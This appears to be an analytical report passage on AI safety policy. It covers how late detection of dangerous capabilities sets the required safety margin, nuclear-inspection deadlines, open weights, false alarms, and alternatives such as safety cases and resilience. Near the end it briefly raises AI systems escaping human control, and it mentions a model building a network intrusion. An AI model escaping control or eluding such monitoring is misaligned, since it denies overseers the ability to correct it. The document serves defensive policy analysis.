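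Stelling and colleagues want developers to keep checking that their safeguards work throughout a model's life, because better agent software, a post-training enhancement, can make new attacks possible even if the model itself stays the same. The median grade for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring against thresholds, was 21 percent. Most companies scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. If users discover a dangerous ability that no policy lists, there may be no threshold for it and no required response.

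The grades apply to what companies promised in 2025, which may differ from what they do. They also predate the third version of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Such wording lets a company respond sensibly to an unclear result, but also lets it delay a response without breaking its policy.

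### A wait that needs no detection

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic introduced a delay that does not depend on anyone recognizing that a model has crossed a threshold. The company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes this as an experimental wait for research that expands AI capabilities.

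Two weeks is just long enough for one of METR's evaluations. It is too short for a large trial with human participants, and shorter than the 25 days OpenAI took to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to declaring it. A suspicion could still emerge during the wait, before the model starts to speed up research. Anthropic loses little by waiting, since capability grows by about 8 percent in two weeks at METR's doubling time of 130.8 days.

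A short wait slows progress more when generations are short. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, but must wait two weeks before using each new model for research. Each generation now takes six weeks, and progress is 3.3 times as fast as in 2024 instead of five times. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Radar Digital gives the proposed restriction as 60 to 90 days. If this were also a wait before each new model could be used for research, the pace would fall to 1.6 times that of 2024 with a 60-day wait and 1.2 times with a 90-day wait.

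The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. The effect also depends on what counts as a new model. If the rule does not cover training checkpoints or an older model with better tools, a developer could gain much of the benefit without waiting. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic wrote in October that rules on releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the speed of research, and it plans to publish a policy framework on the subject by January 15.

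## How much margin late detection requires

Unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait, most safety policies depend on a warning. A developer that expects to recognize a crossing late can set an early-warning threshold well below the capability level that matters. The distance between the two is the *safety margin*. How large it must be depends on how often the developer tests, how quickly it can respond, how fast models improve and how much the tests miss.

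### Adding up the delays

The developer can express both thresholds as base-10 logarithms of effective compute, so a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. Let $W$ be the early-warning threshold, $R$ the real threshold and $g$ the progress in a year, all on this scale.

In the worst case, the newest model passes $W$ the day after a test. The developer waits the full interval $I$ for the next test, takes a time $A$ to analyze the results and decide what they mean, and needs a time $S$ to install the safeguards. Meanwhile, its models advance by $g(I + A + S)$. They can also do more than the tests show. Let $E$ be the part of the elicitation gap that people are likely to close while a model is in use, by finding better prompts, tools or other enhancements. The safeguards are ready in time only if

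$$W + g(I + A + S) + E \le R$$

so the margin $M = R - W$ must satisfy

$$M \ge g(I + A + S) + E$$

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, so that $g = 1$. The developer tests every three months, takes one month to decide and needs two months to install safeguards. During those six months, effective compute grows by a factor of $10^{0.5}$, or 3.2. If users then find enhancements worth five times as much training compute, the margin has to be a factor of 3.2 × 5, or 16. If the enhancements are worth 20 times as much, it has to be a factor of 63.

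The elicitation gap accounts for more than half of the margin in both cases. A delay would have to last more than eight months to require as much margin as a fivefold gap, and almost 16 months to require as much as a twentyfold one. Cutting the delay from six months to three lowers the 16-fold margin to ninefold, while cutting the gap from fivefold to twofold lowers it to sixfold. At this pace, a developer with a large gap gains more from better elicitation than from more frequent tests.

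Faster progress makes the delay more important. The table keeps the six-month delay and changes only the pace.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth during the delay | Margin for a fivefold gap | Margin for a twentyfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 16 | 63 |
| 100 times (twice the pace) | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| 1,000 times (three times the pace) | 32 | 158 | 632 |

If a developer chose a 16-fold margin at the original pace and kept it after the pace doubled, the margin would cover a total delay of only three months. The developer could recover some of the lost time by pausing development as soon as a test raised suspicion. Its models would then advance only during the wait for the test, so $A$ and $S$ would drop out of the sum.

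All this assumes that an ability improves predictably with effective compute. A 16-fold margin requires an alarm that works on a model with a sixteenth of the effective compute of the dangerous one. Snell and colleagues could forecast abilities that had not yet appeared, but only up to 4.3 times the compute of the models they tested. An earlier alarm has to respond to a simpler skill that comes first, and for most dangerous abilities nobody has shown which skill that is.

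### Margins in existing proposals

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) suggest that regulators could lower compute thresholds by "an order of magnitude or so" to allow for future enhancements. A margin of about tenfold would cover a fivefold elicitation gap but not a twentyfold one. They doubt that enhancements will make a model as capable as others trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

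Their tenfold buffer allows for enhancements but not for slow detection. That is reasonable for a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate before training starts when the model will cross it, and prepare safeguards in advance. But better algorithms gradually shrink the buffer. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, algorithms supply the remaining factor of 2.5, and they would use up a tenfold buffer in two and a half years unless regulators updated the threshold.

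A lower threshold also covers more harmless models. Heim and Koessler therefore want developers to be able to drop precautionary safeguards if a model turns out not to need them. The EU AI Act similarly lets a developer try to show that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, creates margin by using low cutoff scores on tests that take little effort to run. A developer may follow light rules while its models score below the cutoffs and have no special training on chemical or biological data. The template leaves the cutoffs blank but says they should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. On one test of laboratory procedures, experts scored 79 percent and GPT-4o scored 57 percent, so a suitable cutoff would be considerably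 lower than 57 percent. This approach cannot help the leading developers, because their models passed any such cutoff long ago.

For more capable models, the template requires a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. If the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security is adequate, it must halt frontier development. Together, these rules limit how much extra margin is needed when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it can increase by at most 3.8 times between one evaluation and the halt that follows the next. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the compute trigger comes before the six-month deadline and the maximum increase is 5.7 times, provided no single model is more than a fourfold step. With six-monthly tests alone, the maximum would be 14 times.

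### Deadlines in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors also have to detect a dangerous step before its consequences follow, and their rules specify how long they have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. It defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The agency also estimates the *conversion time*, how long a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb components.

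| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Oxides and other compounds of these | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The estimates assume that the country has already built its secret workshops, practiced with substitute metals and assembled the rest of the bomb. The deadline therefore makes sense even if inspectors miss those preparations. The agency accepts longer detection times in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

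The goals are still too slow for the most dangerous material. Cochran (2005) estimates in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. That supports the agency's conversion time of 7 to 10 days but makes a goal of one month hard to explain. Cochran also argues that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a country. In the margin formula, the goal allows for the wait between inspections, $I$, but leaves no time for a decision or a response.

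These inspections have a good record where inspectors know what to inspect. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But the basic safeguards were not designed to find undeclared sites, so they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Later agreements gave inspectors wider access, but in 2021 inspectors had still not finished checking for undeclared material and activities in 60 of the 132 countries with such agreements.

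An AI developer could copy the principle by testing often enough to detect an ability before anyone could use it to cause great harm. It would need the equivalent of a conversion time to set the deadline. For computer attacks, that time may be very short. GPT-6 Astra developed a working attack on a browser in 41 hours, and its successor broke into a simulated company network in as little as five hours. Monthly or weekly tests would be too slow, so the developer would have to test before giving people access. Biological weapons would allow more time because laboratory work is slow, but nobody has an estimate as well founded as the one for plutonium.

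The conversion times for nuclear material have also stayed the same, with identical figures in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the IAEA's glossary. In AI, the time available can shrink while a rule is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. The leading country is six months ahead, and both keep adding chips during the pause. The other country needs 12 months to catch up if it begins cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year in, and 5.7 months if it begins two years in.

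A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a year would work at the beginning of such a pause but could fail later. If a country began cheating in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would meet the deadline, but the country would have caught up by then. The time needed to respond also matters. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation can last until month 18.9 if the leader can restart development immediately, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs behind those dates for illustration, but the shrinking window depends only on the cheating country's research speeding up as its stock of chips grows.

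AI inspectors would also have no equivalent of plutonium to track. Baker explains that acquiring the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that its rarity and radiation make it unusually easy to track. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that this physical bottleneck made nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable, though at an enormous cost. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and governments can track the large clusters that train the best models. But a copy of a finished model can run on much less hardware. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, when people run a capable model on their own computers, nobody can detect misuse or enforce the model's safeguards.

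### Weights that nobody can recall

The margin also depends on whether the developer can still act after a late discovery. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can prevent further misuse by adding a filter, removing a tool or withdrawing the model, though it cannot take back instructions that users have already received. Once it publishes the weights, people can copy them and keep using them even if the model proves dangerous.

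For a hosted model, $E$ therefore only has to cover the enhancements that people find before the developer responds. Suppose users discover enhancements worth a factor of five at a steady rate over two years. A developer that needs six months to notice and respond would have to allow for a factor of $5^{1/4}$, or about 1.5. If it had published the weights, it would have to allow for the full factor of five, plus anything found later. A model could therefore have enough margin to be hosted but far too little for its weights to be released.

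Keeping a model on the developer's servers contains an ability only temporarily, because other developers learn to reproduce it with less computing power. Toner (2025) writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that something that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Restricting access to a fixed level of ability becomes harder as more people can reach it. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until governments had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

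Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between when an ability first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. Society can use this time to prepare, for example by strengthening the computer security of power and water companies. Late detection uses up the beginning of the buffer. If comparable open models follow a year behind the best ones, and the developer takes five months to recognize that its model has crossed the threshold, defenders have seven months left.

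Toner proposes lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay the open release of new abilities for a while, and better forecasts can let defenders start preparing before an ability appears. Forecasts offset a detection lag because defenders who already know what is coming do not have to wait for an announcement that the threshold has been crossed. However, the buffer can disappear if a newly discovered technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable. Toner also warns that very fast progress could leave too little time even with good forecasts.

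### The price of an early alarm

At tenfold growth a year, a 16-fold margin amounts to 14 months of progress. A developer that released a model every two months would put safeguards on about seven models before one reached the real threshold. If its tests were accurate and its response quick, those seven models would not have needed the safeguards. A 63-fold margin would raise the number to about eleven. Some of these precautions might still be worthwhile, but customers would have more requests refused and wait longer for products.

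Errors in the tests themselves also cause false alarms. When inspectors compare nuclear accounts with their own measurements, the IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less, to limit how many discrepancies it has to investigate. Suppose an AI developer ran 40 evaluations with a 5 percent false alarm rate, and only one tested a model that had crossed a threshold. The developer would expect about two false alarms. If it had a 90 percent chance of detecting the real crossing, a little under a third of its alarms would be genuine. If it had a 20 percent chance, which the IAEA uses as its low level of detection, fewer than one in ten would be genuine.

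People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A wider margin would not fix an AI developer's test if it were this inaccurate, and would create more alarms for staff to ignore.

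A wide margin can also hold back defensive work. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that limiting the development and spread of certain AI systems impedes useful applications along with harmful ones. The conflict is sharpest in computer security, because the same model can find a flaw for an attacker or for the person who has to fix it. Toner wants defenders to build the newest models' abilities into widely used security software before attackers have equivalent ones. A developer can reduce the conflict by giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but other organizations still have to wait.

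Using the same margin for every safeguard causes more disruption than necessary. At tenfold growth a year, security improvements that take a year to build need a tenfold margin just to cover installation, while a filter that takes two weeks to switch on needs a margin of only about 1.1 times. The developer could start work on the slow safeguards when an alarm set far below the threshold goes off, and turn on the quick ones much closer to the threshold. An early false alarm would then waste some engineering work without blocking any customers.

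### Rules that do not wait for an alarm

If a safeguard covers every model from the start, recognizing a crossing late does not delay the safeguard, and the margin does not need to allow for testing, deciding or installing. The monitoring rule that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach comes close to this, though the monitoring takes a lot of computing power.

A permanent safeguard still has to be strong enough for abilities that nobody has discovered. Monitoring that catches one model may fail to catch its successor, and a developer that never tests for the new ability will not know that it needs something better. The safeguard may also not be running, as with the gap in the coverage of Anthropic's weapons filters, which no capability evaluation would have revealed. A developer that relies on a permanent safeguard therefore replaces some tests of the model with tests of the safeguard,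 which are often easier because the developer knows exactly what the safeguard is supposed to do.

A stricter alternative is to require evidence of safety before each increase in scale. METR's template calls this evidence a *safety case*, a written argument that the increase will not take a model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside organization has to approve it. If the evidence is unclear, the developer must install the safeguards anyway or stop, so a slow decision delays the developer instead of exposing the public to the risk.

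The size of each step then replaces progress during the delay in the margin calculation. With a fivefold elicitation gap, the margin is 20 times for fourfold steps and 10 times for twofold steps. Faster progress doesn't raise either margin, but it does require the developer to write safety cases more often. At tenfold growth a year, the developer would need a new one about every seven months for fourfold steps, or about every three and a half months for twofold steps, and twice as often if the pace doubled.

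Weak elicitation can still defeat this rule, because misleadingly low scores may lead a reviewer to approve a dangerous step. METR therefore requires testers to try as hard as a malicious person with the model's weights might, including by fine-tuning it. Saturated tests cause the opposite problem, since the rule would have required Anthropic to keep strong safeguards in place or stop once its models saturated its quick biology tests.

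A developer that stops alone may also lose its lead to others with weaker rules. In the main example of Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. The 81 percent comes from fitting the model to an assumed scenario, not from measuring any real country. A leader might have time to resolve one uncertain result, but it could not take repeated long pauses unless others agreed to pause too.

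The third alternative is to make society harder to harm. Kapoor and colleagues consider this resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely mainly on alignment or on restricting access. Bernardi and colleagues define the aim as reducing the harm expected once a given ability has spread to a given extent. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, and planning how to recover from large cyberattacks.

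These measures work whether or not anyone has noticed a crossing. They can also protect against abilities that users discover after release and against models whose weights are public. But they are slow, so they have to begin before anyone detects the ability. If models improve tenfold a year and a government waits for an alarm before starting a two-year program, models will have improved a hundredfold by the time it finishes, and any elicitation gap would add to that. Present efforts may already be behind, since Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

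Resilience also works much better for some thresholds than for others. Vaccines and secure software can limit what a criminal achieves with a model, but they do little about AI systems that speed up AI research inside a developer. Kapoor and colleagues still want early warnings of that ability, and they plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. Safeguards against that danger have to be in place inside the company before its staff start using the model.
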